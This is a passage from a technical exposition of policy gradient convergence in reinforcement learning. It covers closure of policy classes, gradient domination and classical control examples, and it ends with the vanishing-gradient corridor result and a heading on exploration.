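- **No bad stationary points in the one-period problem.** For every policy π in the class, every stationary point of B over the class's parameters minimises B over the class.

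The second condition is usually easier to check, because d and Q no longer depend on the parameters. When the parameters are action probabilities, B is linear in them. B is also linear in the parameter of the two-state example, so that example can violate only the closure condition.

The policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in both states, so the next state has the same distribution from either one. The expected discounted total cost J(s) from state s therefore differs between the two states only by the cost of the current period, and J(left) − J(right) = (1 + θ) − 2(1 − θ) = 3θ − 1. Going right instead of left then adds 1.9 − 2.7θ to the cost in the left state and −1.1 − 2.7θ in the right state. The second quantity is always negative, and the first is positive for every θ below about 0.70. For all these θ, the improved policy goes left from the left state and right from the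 right state. No single θ can represent that policy, so closure fails.

Closure thus also fails between 0.32 and 0.70, but descent still reaches the optimum because the agent is on the right often enough for the gain there to dominate. Closure is sufficient for success but not necessary.

Closure is also a weaker requirement than including every policy. If the operator of the machine that wears out always runs a fresh machine and services a worn one with probability θ, then a fresh machine is worth more than a worn one for every θ. The best one-step improvement is therefore to run the fresh machine and always service the worn one, which is the policy at θ = 1. So this class is closed, as are the natural policy classes in linear-quadratic control and optimal stopping, two classical control problems.

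### Why a closed class has no bad stationary points

Theorem 1 of Bhandari and Russo states that if both conditions hold, a parameter value is a stationary point of ℓ exactly when its policy is optimal. The theorem also assumes that the relevant derivatives exist and that the start distribution μ covers every state the optimal policy visits.

The proof uses the one-step gain G(s) = J(s) − minₐ Q(s,a), which is the improvement from taking the action with the lowest Q(s,a) once in state s and then returning to the current policy. The gain is never negative, because J(s) is an average of Q(s,a) over the policy's actions.

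If θ is a stationary point of ℓ, it is also stationary in its own one-period problem, because the gradients of ℓ and B agree there. By the second condition, no policy in the class has a lower one-period cost than the current policy, whose cost is Σₛ d(s)J(s). By closure, the class contains a policy that minimizes Q(s,a) in every state, and its one-period cost is Σₛ d(s) minₐ Q(s,a). The first sum therefore cannot exceed the second, so their difference, Σₛ d(s)G(s), is at most zero. Since no term is negative, G must be zero in every state that the current policy visits.

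These states include every possible initial state, because d(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s). By assumption, they then also include every state the optimal policy visits. The performance difference lemma bounds ℓ(θ) − ℓ* by Σₛ d*(s)G(s), where ℓ* is the optimal cost and d* is the optimal policy's visitation distribution. This sum is zero, so the policy is optimal.

In the two-state example, the argument fails at the step that uses closure. At θ = 0 the weighted gain is 0.05 · 1.1 = 0.055, but only a policy outside the class can achieve it.

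Scherrer and Geist gave guarantees of this kind in 2014 for convex policy classes, where a mixture of two policies in the class is also in the class. Theorem 1 does not need convexity, so it applies to threshold rules, such as accepting any offer above a certain price, even though a mixture of two threshold rules is not a threshold rule.

### Carrying gradient domination over

Theorem 1 covers only exact stationary points. Theorem 2 extends it to nearly stationary ones by transferring gradient domination from the one-period problem to the full one. The definition is slightly more general than before. A function f is (c, m)-gradient dominated if, for every x,

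f(x) − min f ≤ max over x′ of [ c ∇f(x) · (x − x′) − (m/2) ‖x − x′‖² ]

With m = 0, the right-hand side is c times the largest first-order gain, as in the lemma of Agarwal and colleagues. A positive m makes the condition stronger, and without constraints the right-hand side equals c²‖∇f(x)‖²/(2m). Halving the gradient norm therefore cuts the bound on the remaining distance to a quarter.

The transfer needs a constant to relate one-step gains to the total distance from the optimum. The effective concentrability coefficient κ is the smallest number for which

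Σₛ μ(s) (J(s) − J*(s)) ≤ κ/(1 − γ) · Σₛ μ(s) G(s)

holds for every policy in the class, where J* is the optimal total cost. If κ is small, a policy that is far from optimal must have sizeable one-step gains in states where episodes begin. The coefficient is never larger than the distribution mismatch coefficient D. It can be smaller, because the inequality has to hold only for the cost functions that the class can produce. In the two-state example both equal 1.9, and the policy with θ ≈ 0.70 makes the inequality tight.

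The proof is a chain of three steps:

ℓ(θ) − ℓ* ≤ κ Σₛ μ(s)G(s) ≤ κ/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s)G(s) = κ/(1 − γ) · [B(θ) − min B]

The first step uses the definition of κ, and the second uses d(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s) again. The last step needs closure, which makes the minimum of B over the class as low as the minimum over all policies. If B is (c, m)-gradient dominated, the bracket has an upper bound that depends on the gradient of B, which is also the gradient of ℓ. So ℓ is gradient dominated too, with both constants multiplied by κ/(1 − γ).

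An early preprint inverted this factor, which would imply that a worse start distribution speeds up convergence. Bhandari and Russo's *Global Optimality of PG methods*, the appendix to the journal version, gives the correct factor.

With m = 0 and a smooth objective on a bounded parameter set, projected gradient descent has an error of order 1/√T after T steps. In the tabular case this is, up to a constant factor, the bound of Agarwal and colleagues with κ in place of D. With m > 0, no constraints and a β-smooth objective, convergence is geometric. Inserting the transferred constants into the standard rate shows that each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most

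1 − (1 − γ)m / (κc²β)

### Classes that are almost closed

Few practical policy classes are exactly closed. Theorem 5 of Bhandari and Russo allows an error ε: for every policy in the class, the lowest one-period cost within the class may exceed the lowest over all policies by up to ε. If the second condition still holds, every stationary point satisfies

ℓ(θ) − ℓ* ≤ κε / (1 − γ)

The chain from Theorem 2 also proves this, except that the weighted gain Σₛ d(s)G(s) at a stationary point is at most ε instead of zero.

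The factor 1/(1 − γ) can turn a small error into a large loss. In the two-state example, the largest closure error is 0.67, at the peak of the cost curve, and the theorem's bound is about 12.8. That bound is uninformative because no policy can cost more than 2 per period. But the proof uses only the error at the stationary point. At θ = 0 that error is 0.055, about half a percent of the one-period cost of 10.05. The bound becomes 1.9 · 0.055/0.1 ≈ 1.05, and the true loss is 0.95. So a class can be very nearly closed at a given policy, and descent can still get stuck there at almost the full possible cost.

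Theorem 5 compares a stationary point with the best of all policies, not just the best in the class, so a small enough ε also shows that the class contains a good policy. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It also assumes the second condition, which is a lot to assume for a neural network, because even the one-period problem may have bad stationary points. ε is hard to measure in a large problem because it is a maximum over every policy in the class.

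### State aggregation

These quantities have a clear meaning in state aggregation. The designer divides the states into groups, for example by rounding a robot's position to the nearest grid cell, and the policy uses the same action probabilities for every state in a group. The one-period objective is linear in these probabilities, so the second condition holds automatically. The two-state example is an aggregation with both states in one group.

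Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, measures the quality of a grouping by ε_φ, the largest difference in Q between two states of the same group for the same action, under any policy in the class. The closure error is at most ε_φ. In each group, take the state with the lowest minimum Q-value and the action that attains it. If every state in the group uses that action, each state's Q-value is at most ε_φ above its own minimum. Theorem 5 therefore bounds the loss at a stationary point by κε_φ/(1 − γ).

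Russo improves this bound to 2ε_φ, provided the initial state has a positive probability of being in each group. With γ = 0.99, κ = 10 and ε_φ = 0.01, the bound falls from 10 to 0.02.

The improvement comes from a state-by-state argument. At a stationary point, the action chosen for a group is the best one on average over the group's states, so for any other action, there is at least one state in the group where the chosen action is no worse. Each action's value differs by at most ε_φ between any two states in the group, so the chosen action is within 2ε_φ of the best in every state. The policy's average loss per period is therefore also at most 2ε_φ. Because the bound holds in every state, the proof doesn't need to convert the current policy's visitation into the optimal policy's, and both κ and 1/(1 − γ) disappear.

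This is consistent with the two-state example, where ε_φ is 2 and the new bound is also vacuous. The closure error there is small, at 0.055, only because the policy rarely visits the right state, whereas ε_φ does not depend on how often the policy visits a state.

Policy gradient can also use a given aggregation better than approximate policy iteration, which fits an aggregated Q and then switches fully to the action that looks best. Russo constructs problems in which approximate policy iteration's loss per period grows in proportion to ε_φ/(1 − γ). In a simulation with 200 states, γ = 0.99 and ε_φ = 1, it found the optimal policy in its second iteration but ended up alternating between two bad policies. Projected gradient ascent with a small constant step converged to the optimum. A second simulation shows that weighting the fit by how often the current policy visits each state does not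 fix approximate policy iteration on its own. If the algorithm also moves only part of the way towards the new policy at each step, it becomes identical to a version of policy gradient.

The proof relies on being able to change the policy in one group without changing it in any other. In a linear model or a neural network, adjusting the policy for one state can also change it in distant states, and Russo leaves the extension to such models open.

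### Replacing closure with a weaker condition

Closure may be too much to ask of a general policy class. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, consider it improbable, in a problem without special structure, unless the class contains nearly all policies. They assume an inequality about the objective instead, called variational gradient dominance. In the notation used here, it requires constants C and ε_v such that, for every policy π in the class Π,

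ℓ(π) − min over Π of ℓ ≤ C · max over π̃ in Π of ∇ℓ(π) · (π − π̃) + ε_v

The left-hand side measures the distance to the best policy in the class, which may not be optimal overall. For convex classes, Sherman and colleagues prove that policy mirror descent converges to that policy up to the error ε_v. At each step, this algorithm minimises the one-period objective plus a penalty for moving far from the current policy. With exact steps and a squared-distance penalty, the remaining error after k steps is of order k^(−2/3), and the bound doesn't grow with the number of states.

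A general form of closure implies variational gradient dominance, but the converse is false. Sherman and colleagues give a counterexample using a small MDP and a policy class that does not contain the optimal policy. The cost is convex over this class, so descent finds the best policy in the class, while guarantees based on closure allow an error larger than the highest possible total cost. In contrast, the class in the two-state example contains the optimal policy, but descent may not find it.

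The weaker condition does not help with the two-state example. The class is convex, but the first-order gain at θ = 0 is zero, so ε_v must be at least 0.95, the entire distance to the optimum. The example shows a limitation of variational gradient dominance, which comes close to assuming a good landscape directly, whereas closure is a property of the policy class that implies one. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker condition combines an assumption about exploration with an assumption that there are no bad stationary points.

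The advantage of this condition is that researchers can partly measure it. In a second paper, *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) estimate its constants in several standard test environments and report reasonable values. They argue that closure and coverage are much harder to check. The measurement is only partial because the inequality contains the best value in the class, which is usually unknown. If every training run in the two-state problem began below θ = 0.32, the lowest cost observed would be 1.05, and the policy at θ = 0 would appear to satisfy the condition perfectly.

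### Could another algorithm do without closure?

In the two-state problem, trying a hundred values of θ would find the optimum, so the failure comes from searching locally. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, study how many sampled episodes any algorithm would need when the class is too large to try every policy. They call closure "policy completeness". The older algorithm policy search by dynamic programming optimises the last decision first and works backwards. It needs only a polynomial number of samples if closure holds and episodes can begin from a distribution that covers the states well. Without closure, this algorithm and conservative policy iteration can both fail, even if the class contains an optimal policy and the start distribution covers the states well.

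When the class need not contain an optimal policy, no algorithm can guarantee efficient learning from such a start distribution. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a precise version for problems with H successive decisions between two actions. Coverage in these problems is excellent, because no policy in the class visits any state more than six times as often as the start distribution does. Yet any deterministic algorithm that must return a policy from the class within 1/16 of the best needs a number of samples exponential in H on some of these problems. The difficulty comes from having to learn about the problem through samples, and exact gradients from a known model would avoid it.

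Krishnamurthy and colleagues find an efficient algorithm for problems in which a small number of hidden states generate all the observations. The algorithm needs a good start distribution and a simulator that can return to any state it has already visited. They leave open whether a good start distribution alone would be enough for some algorithm when the policy class contains an optimal policy but is not closed.

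## Three classical control problems where a restricted policy class is safe

The two-state example shows that restricting the policy class can create a suboptimal stationary point where policy gradient can get stuck. But when the state space is continuous, a program cannot search over every policy. Bhandari and Russo study three textbook problems in which the usual policy class is tiny compared with the set of all policies, and prove that every stationary point is still optimal. In two of the problems, the class is closed under policy improvement. In the third, the class may not be closed, and the proof uses the finite horizon instead.

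### Linear-quadratic control

Linear-quadratic control is a standard model for steering a physical system, such as a drone that has to hold its position. The state s is a vector of deviations from the target, and the action a is a vector of corrections. The system follows

s_{t+1} = M s_t + N a_t

and each period costs sᵀCs + aᵀRa. The matrices C and R are positive definite, so every deviation and every correction costs something. A linear policy sets a = −Ks, and its parameters are the entries of the feedback matrix K. This class excludes all nonlinear and random rules, but classical control theory shows that it contains an optimal policy.

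Under a linear policy the next state is (M − NK)s, so the state t periods ahead depends on the t-th power of M − NK. The total cost is therefore a complicated function of K, and is infinite if K lets deviations grow too fast. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) averages two good controllers to show that the cost is not convex in K. In the example, M and N are 3×3 identity matrices. One feedback matrix turns the state (s₁, s₂, s₃) into (10s₃, s₁, 0), and another turns it into (10s₂, 0, s₁). Each brings any initial state to zero within three periods. Their average turns the state into (5s₂ + 5s₃, s₁/2, s₁/2), which multiplies the first component by 5 every two periods. Its undiscounted cost is infinite, although both controllers have finite costs.

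The one-period problem is much simpler. A stable linear policy, meaning one with finite total cost from every state, has a total cost of the form J(s) = sᵀPs, where the matrix P depends on K. The action value is then

Q(s,a) = sᵀCs + aᵀRa + γ(Ms + Na)ᵀP(Ms + Na)

This is a convex quadratic function of a. Setting its derivative to zero gives the cheapest action, a = −K̄s, with

K̄ = γ(R + γNᵀPN)⁻¹NᵀPM

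The best one-step improvement of a linear policy is thus another linear policy, so the class is closed.

Theorem 1 does not apply, because it assumes bounded costs per period and a quadratic cost has no upper bound. Bhandari and Russo prove the result separately, as Lemma 5, by constructing a downhill direction at every suboptimal policy. Let K be stable but not optimal, and let K_α = (1 − α)K + αK̄, which moves a fraction α of the way from K to its improvement K̄. Since Q is convex in the action, following K_α for one period and K from then on costs at most J(s) − αG(s), where G(s) is the one-step gain from the previous section. Extending K_α to each later period in turn cannot raise the cost, so the total cost of K_α is also at most J(s) − αG(s).

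So as K starts to move towards K̄, the expected cost falls at a rate no smaller than the average of G(s₀) over the initial states. G is a nonnegative quadratic function, and it is positive somewhere because K is not optimal. Its average is positive if the initial states vary in every direction, or more precisely if the matrix E[s₀s₀ᵀ] is positive definite. The gradient at K is then nonzero.

This is a mild requirement on the start distribution, which does not have to resemble the states an optimal controller visits. Bhandari and Russo bound the concentrability coefficient κ by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of E[s₀s₀ᵀ], multiplied by (1 − γ)/(1 − γ‖M − NK*‖²). The second factor is at most 1 if the optimal controller K* never lengthens the state vector, and it becomes large if K* is barely stable.

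### A controller with one number

Suppose that s and a are single numbers, M, N, C and R all equal 1, and s₀ is 1 or −1. We leave out discounting, as Fazel and colleagues do. The policy a = −ks multiplies the deviation by 1 − k each period, and its total cost is

L(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²) for 0 < k < 2

Outside that range the cost is infinite. At k = 1 the controller removes the whole deviation at once, and the total cost is 2. The one-step improvement is k̄ = L/(1 + L), so repeating it gives the following sequence.

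| k | Total cost | Improved k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1.625 | 13/21 ≈ 0.619 |
| 13/21 | 1.61804 | 0.618 |

The optimum is k ≈ 0.618, with a cost of about 1.618. The derivative of L at k = 1 is 2, so gradient descent from there also lowers k. With a step size of 0.1, it passes through 0.80, 0.70 and 0.66 and comes within 0.01 of the optimum after five steps. With a step size of 0.5, the first step lands on k = 0, where the controller does nothing and the cost is infinite.

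This one-dimensional cost is convex wherever it is finite, so it lacks the non-convexity of the 3×3 example, but it shows why the usual smoothness assumption fails. The cost grows without limit as k approaches 0 or 2, so no constant β bounds how fast its gradient changes over the whole range. The remedy is to start from a stable policy and take steps small enough never to increase the cost. Descent then stays among policies at least as good as the first one, and over that set the gradient changes at a bounded rate.

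### What Fazel and colleagues had already proved

Fazel and colleagues worked directly with the closed-form expressions available for linear systems. Let Σ* be the sum over time of E[sₜsₜᵀ] under the optimal controller, σ the smallest eigenvalue of E[s₀s₀ᵀ], and r the smallest eigenvalue of R. They prove that every stable K satisfies

L(K) − L(K*) ≤ ‖Σ*‖/(σ²r) · ‖∇L(K)‖²

This is gradient domination with a squared gradient, which leads to geometric convergence. In the one-dimensional example, ‖Σ*‖ is about 1.17, so at k = 1 the bound is 1.17 · 2² ≈ 4.7, while the true distance to the optimum is 0.38. An earlier line of the same proof gives a bound of 0.39. The final form is looser mainly because it replaces R + NᵀPN (3 in this example) with R and drops a factor of 4.

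Policy iteration with full steps comes within ε of the optimum in at most ‖Σ*‖/σ times the logarithm of the ratio of the initial distance to ε. Plain gradient descent needs more steps, by a factor polynomial in the problem's constants. Fazel and colleagues also prove a version without a known model, which perturbs K at random, simulates the system and estimates the gradient from the resulting costs. The number of simulations it needs is also polynomial. All these results assume a stable initial controller, which can be hard to find for an unfamiliar system.

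Later papers extended this beyond the basic model. *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control Problem in Infinite Horizon* (2024) proves gradient domination for a stochastic version, again assuming that initial states vary in every direction. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) covers systems that are only approximately linear-quadratic.

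### Optimal stopping

A person selling a house receives one offer per period and must accept or reject it. The state of the market, or context x, changes at random, independently of the seller's decisions. In context x the offer y has a probability density q_x, which is positive everywhere between a lowest and a highest offer. Accepting ends the process and pays y. Rejecting is free, but later payments are discounted. The policy has one parameter per context, a threshold θ_x, and accepts any offer of at least θ_x.

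To check closure, let c(x) be the discounted value of rejecting an offer in context x and following the current thresholds afterwards. Whatever those thresholds are, the best decision now is to accept if y exceeds c(x). This is also a threshold rule, so the class is closed.

For example, suppose there is a single context, offers are uniform between 1 and 2, and γ = 0.9. A seller who accepts everything earns 1.5 on average, so rejecting an offer is worth 0.9 · 1.5 = 1.35. Raising the threshold to 1.35 increases expected revenue to 1.589. The optimal threshold is about 1.435, which yields 1.595.

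The one-period objective has a simple derivative with respect to each threshold:

d(x) q_x(θ_x) (c(x) − θ_x)

Here d(x) is the discounted share of time spent in context x. The derivative is positive when the threshold is below c(x) and negative when it is above, so the only stationary threshold is the best one. If c(x) is below every possible offer, the best threshold is the lowest offer. By Theorem 1, the full objective has no suboptimal stationary points either.

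The factor q_x(θ_x) affects the speed. Moving a threshold changes the decision only for offers close to it, and if such offers are rare, the gradient is small even when the threshold is far from c(x). Lemma 9 of Bhandari and Russo accounts for this. It states that the one-period objective is gradient dominated with constant

β = (largest offer density) / (smallest offer density)

where both extremes are over all contexts and offers. For uniform offers in a single context, β is 1. If some offers are 50 times as likely as others, β is 50 and the guarantee is 50 times weaker.

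For the full objective, Theorem 2 multiplies β by κ/(1 − γ). Bhandari and Russo show that κ is at most 1 if the initial contexts follow the long-run distribution of the market when nobody ever sells. The seller can sample from that distribution by simulating the market and rejecting every offer.

### Inventory control

In each of a fixed number of periods, a shop orders stock, then random demand arrives, and the shop pays for ordering, for holding unsold items and for demand it cannot meet immediately. A base-stock policy sets a target stock level θ_h for each period h. If the stock is below θ_h, the shop orders enough to reach it, and otherwise it orders nothing. Inventory theory shows that some base-stock policy is optimal.

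However, the class is not always closed. Suppose there are three periods with a demand of one unit in each, an ordering cost of 1 per unit, a holding cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 3.5. The current targets are 1 in the second period and 0 in the third, so the shop does not order stock for the last customer. This table gives the total cost for each stock level the shop could order up to in the first period.

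| Initial stock | Raise to 1 | Raise to 2 | Raise to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 2 | – | 4.5 | 4 |

With one unit in stock, it is best to order nothing, and with two, to order one more, because the extra unit then covers the neglected last period. A base-stock policy never orders more when it has more stock. Bhandari and Russo assume continuous demand, but a narrow spread of demand around one unit would not change the comparison.

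Their Theorem 3 replaces closure with weaker conditions for finite-horizon problems. Each period must have its own parameters, and the policy class must contain an optimal policy. The one-period problem must have no suboptimal stationary points when all later decisions are optimal, but it may have them when later decisions are poor. Every stationary point of the full objective is then optimal.

The proof works backwards from the last period. Nothing follows that period, so its one-period problem does not depend on any other parameter, and at a stationary point the policy must act optimally there. The policy is then optimal after the second-to-last period, so that period's one-period problem has no suboptimal stationary points either. The class contains an optimal rule for this period, so the policy must be optimal here too, and the same argument applies to each earlier period. In the shop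 example, raising the last target from 0 saves 2.5 per unit whenever the shop starts that period without stock, so the example's targets are not a stationary point, even though they make the first period's decision awkward.

The one-period condition holds because, if later orders are optimal, the expected cost is a convex function of the stock level after ordering. Raising a target matters only when the stock is below it, and in those cases the shop always orders up to the target. The derivative of the expected cost with respect to the target therefore has the same sign as the slope of that convex function at the target.

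Theorem 3 requires the start distribution to cover every state that any policy in the class can reach, while Theorem 1 requires it to cover only the states an optimal policy visits. For the shop, some simulated episodes must begin in each later period, with the full range of possible stock levels. Otherwise, if the current policy reaches a period only with high stock, the episodes might give no information about what to do there with low stock. Theorem 3 also gives no convergence rate.

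Backward induction cannot start when one parameter controls every period. In the two-state example at θ = 0, going right from the left state would help only if the agent also stayed right afterwards, but those later decisions use the same θ. A finite horizon with a separate θ_h for each period would not meet the conditions either. In the last period, staying left costs 1 and going right costs 2, so an optimal policy must keep the agent on its current side. A class that chooses sides with the same probability in both states does not contain that policy.

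### When the controller cannot see the state

The results for linear-quadratic control assume that the controller observes the whole state. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, it receives only noisy measurements, so it needs a memory, which is a vector that it updates with each measurement and uses to choose its action. There is an optimal controller whose memory has as many components as the system's state, and a controller with a memory of this size is called full-order.

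This setting again has bad stationary points. Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, show that all of them are non-minimal controllers, meaning that a smaller memory would produce the same behaviour. For example, the gradient is zero when the system is stable without any control and the controller neither writes measurements to its memory nor uses the memory to act. Doing only one of these would not change the cost, because measurements affect the actions only if the controller does both. The gradient was zero for the same reason in the two-decision problem when both decisions were always wrong. *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2022) notes that the cost is not gradient dominated and that plain gradient descent can get stuck around such points.

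It remained unclear whether any of these points was a true local minimum. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Zheng and Tang, 2026) proves that none is. The proof adds a disconnected memory component that decays at a rate λ. In the simplest case, connecting its input by a small amount x and its output by a small amount y changes the cost, to second order, by a multiple of xy. If the controller is suboptimal, that multiple is non-zero for almost every λ, so the cost falls in some direction. A suboptimal stationary point of the full-order problem already has redundant memory. Replacing that memory with components that have a random λ turns the point into an escapable saddle without changing the controller's size or behaviour.

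This guarantee depends on the controller having enough memory. Zheng and Tang give a system with a two-dimensional state and restrict the controller to one memory component. The stabilising controllers then form separate regions, and the cost becomes infinite at their boundaries. The best controller in the class has a cost of about 7.44, but another region contains a local minimum with a cost of about 17.97, and gradient descent with small steps cannot leave that region. The minimum is strict except for rescalings of the memory, which do not affect behaviour. Adding a second memory component turns it into a saddle.

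## A long corridor with one distant reward: exact gradients that are almost zero

In the two-decision problem, starting every episode at the first decision caused only a mild delay. Agarwal and colleagues extend that problem to a long corridor, where the delay becomes enormous. The gradients are exact and the policy class contains every policy, so the delay arises only because the start distribution doesn't cover the corridor.

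The corridor has H + 2 states, s₀ to s_{H+1}. Every episode begins at s₀, and the agent always moves from there to s₁. In each of the states s₁ to s_H it has four actions, one of which moves it forward one state while the other three move it back one. Once the agent reaches the last state, it receives a reward of 1 in every period from then on, and no other state gives any reward. The discount factor is γ = H/(H+1), so 1/(1 − γ) = H + 1. With H = 600, always going forward has a value of about 221.

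### Why a wandering agent almost never arrives

Suppose the agent chooses each action with probability 1/4. Let tᵢ be the expected number of moves it needs to get from sᵢ to s_{i+1}. For s₀ this is 1. In any later state the agent makes one move, and with probability 3/4 that move takes it back a state, so it must regain its place and try again:

tᵢ = 1 + ¾ (t_{i−1} + tᵢ), which gives tᵢ = 4 + 3t_{i−1}

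The first values are 1, 7, 25 and 79. Each state takes about three times as long as the one before, and the whole corridor takes about 10²⁸⁷ moves when H = 600. Discounting makes rewards negligible after a few thousand periods, so this policy has a value of about 10⁻²⁸². Policies with lower forward probabilities have even lower values.

Choosing a better initial policy doesn't solve the problem. In each state, at least one of the four actions has a probability of 1/4 or less, so for any initial policy there is a corridor in which the forward action has at most that probability in every state.

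The corridor's length alone does not make the gradient almost zero. If wrong actions left the agent where it was, the random policy would take four moves on average to advance from each state. Its value would then be about 11, and its gradient would have a norm of about 7. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a different model, where an agent moves through continuous space towards a target. Learning time in that model grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of time steps.

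### The vanishing-gradient result

Proposition 4.1 of Agarwal and colleagues uses the direct parameterisation, with three free probabilities per state and the fourth equal to the remainder. It assumes that every probability is strictly between 0 and 1 and that every forward probability is below 1/4. Then for every order k up to H/(40 log 2H) − 1,

‖∇ᵏV(s₀)‖ ≤ (1/3)^(H/4)

and the policy is far from optimal:

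V*(s₀) − V(s₀) ≥ (H+1)/8 − (H+1)²/3^H

Here ∇ᵏV is the array of all k-th order partial derivatives, so k = 1 gives the gradient and k = 2 the Hessian. The norm is the largest value the array can produce when applied to vectors of length 1.

The condition on k covers the gradient only when H is at least 562. At H = 600, the gradient's length is at most 3⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷², and the policy falls short of the optimum by at least 75. Both bounds are conservative. For the uniformly random policy, direct calculation gives a gradient of length about 10⁻²⁸⁰ and a shortfall of 221.

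Even the weaker bound rules out progress in practice. If every forward probability starts at 0.2, gradient ascent with a step size of 1 needs more than 10⁷⁰ steps before any of them reaches 1/4. On a computer that stores 16 significant digits, the probabilities would never change, because adding 10⁻⁷² to 0.2 gives the same stored number.

Estimating the gradient from sampled episodes doesn't help either, since the estimate is zero unless some episode reaches the reward. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves a general bound showing that the policy gradient vanishes as the probability of receiving any reward goes to zero.

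### Why every derivative is small

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the current policy. The proof works with

M = (I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

The entry M(a,b) is the expected discounted number of visits to state b when the agent starts from state a. Only the last state pays, so V(s₀) = M(0, H+1). The forward probability θ_h in state h appears in just two entries of P, and differentiating the inverse gives

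∂V(s₀)/∂θ_h = γ M(0,h) · [M(h+1, H+1) − M(h−1, H+1)]

The first factor is how often the agent visits state h, and the bracket is the value of the state ahead minus the value of the state behind. Near the start of the corridor, visits are frequent but the bracket is tiny, because the agent rarely reaches the reward from either neighbour. Near the end, the bracket is large but the agent hardly ever gets there. The product is small everywhere because the paths from the start to h and from h to the reward together span the whole corridor.

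To make this precise, the proof shows that visits fall by at least a factor α with each further state. The agent can enter a state only by moving forward from the one before or back from the one after. If p̄ is the largest forward probability and p the smallest, a decay factor α is consistent with these flows when

γ(p̄ + (1 − p)α²) ≤ α

When every forward probability is 1/4 and γ is close to 1, the smallest such α is about 1/3. It is at most 1/√3 in every case the proposition covers.

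Each further differentiation splits one factor of M into two. The journeys in the resulting product still span the corridor, except for at most two states per split. The k-th derivative is therefore a sum of at most 2ᵏk! products, each of order at most (H+1)^(k+2) α^(H−2k). The number of products and the powers of H + 1 both grow with k. Once k exceeds roughly H/log H, they can outweigh the exponential decay, which is why the proposition limits k.

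### Curvature does not help

Some optimisation methods can escape saddle points even though the gradient there is zero. The cubic regularisation of Nesterov and Polyak (2006) uses the Hessian to find a direction in which the function curves upwards. Jin and colleagues (2017) showed that small random perturbations also allow escape, because gradient ascent amplifies any perturbation that points in such a direction. Either method would escape the bad corner of the two-decision problem, where the Hessian has an eigenvalue of +r.

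The corridor has no useful curvature. At H = 600, the inequalities in the proof bound the norm of the Hessian by about 10⁻¹²⁸, and from H = 900 the proposition covers the Hessian directly. Saddle-escape theorems guarantee reaching a point where the gradient is small and no direction curves upwards noticeably. Almost any bad policy in the corridor already meets both conditions, so these theorems do not imply that the method finds a good policy.

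### What the result leaves open

The corridor is a plateau without a local optimum. The state ahead is always worth more than the state behind, so raising any forward probability raises the value. In exact arithmetic, projected gradient ascent would eventually reach the optimal policy. Policy iteration with exact values would reach it in one round, because its updates don't depend on how often the agent visits each state.

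The proposition covers only the direct parameterisation, but the softmax gradient is even smaller because it has an extra factor of π(a|s). The proposition does not apply to the natural policy gradient, which cancels the visitation weights.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that some algorithms that learn from experience, such as the exploration algorithms E³ (2002) and R-MAX (2003), solve the corridor with a polynomial number of samples. R-MAX plans as if any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward. In this corridor, each action always has the same outcome in a given state, so an agent that remembers what it has tried makes at most three mistakes per state. Each mistake adds two moves, so the agent can reach the reward in about 4,200 moves if nothing interrupts it.

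### Starting episodes anywhere

None of this contradicts the convergence theorem for projected gradient ascent, because the distribution mismatch coefficient D is infinite when every episode begins at s₀.

The first form of the gradient domination lemma, which compares the two policies' visitations directly, still holds, but its bound is too loose to be useful. For the random policy with H = 600, the largest ratio of visitations is about 10²⁸⁴. Multiplying this ratio by the first-order gain gives an upper bound of about 130,000 on the shortfall, but no policy's value can exceed 601. Agarwal and colleagues put the ratio at order 4^H, but for forward probabilities close to 1/4 it grows more like 3^H, because the agent can also arrive after taking some steps back.

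Now suppose episodes begin in all 602 states equally often. The optimal policy spends about 1/601 of its discounted time in each state it passes through, so D is about 1 if we count only states with a decision. Under the random policy, an episode visits s₆₀₀ about 2/602 times on average, and going forward from there is worth about 530 more than going back. The derivative for going forward is therefore about 1.8. Gradient ascent quickly improves the last few decisions, which makes the states before them more valuable, and the improvement spreads back towards s₀.

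The convergence theorem then guarantees an error of at most 1 within about 7 × 10²¹ steps. Doubling the length of the corridor multiplies this bound by only about 130, whereas with a single starting state, doubling the length roughly squares the minimum number of steps needed to leave the plateau.

*Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in a five-state corridor with two actions. The initial policy always moves away from the reward. When every episode starts in the same state, the gradient at this policy is exactly zero, so policy gradient never leaves it. The paper calls this policy a local maximum, although its return of zero is the lowest possible. When the starting state was drawn uniformly, policy gradient found the optimum after slow initial progress. Looking at least four moves ahead when computing action values also solved the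 problem with the single starting state.

Penalties can make poor coverage worse. In a 10 × 10 grid, Koren and colleagues placed a reward of 10 in the corner opposite the start and two traps, each with a penalty of 10, closer to the start. When every episode began at that start, policy gradient with a small step size learned to avoid the traps by staying in the starting corner. When starting states were drawn uniformly, it did about as well as the lookahead method.

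Softmax ascent may fail to reach the optimum when some states have zero start probability. Agarwal and colleagues had left open whether it needs every state to have a positive start probability. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example where a state has zero start probability and ascent converges to a suboptimal policy if it starts close enough to that policy.

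### Building coverage through exploration

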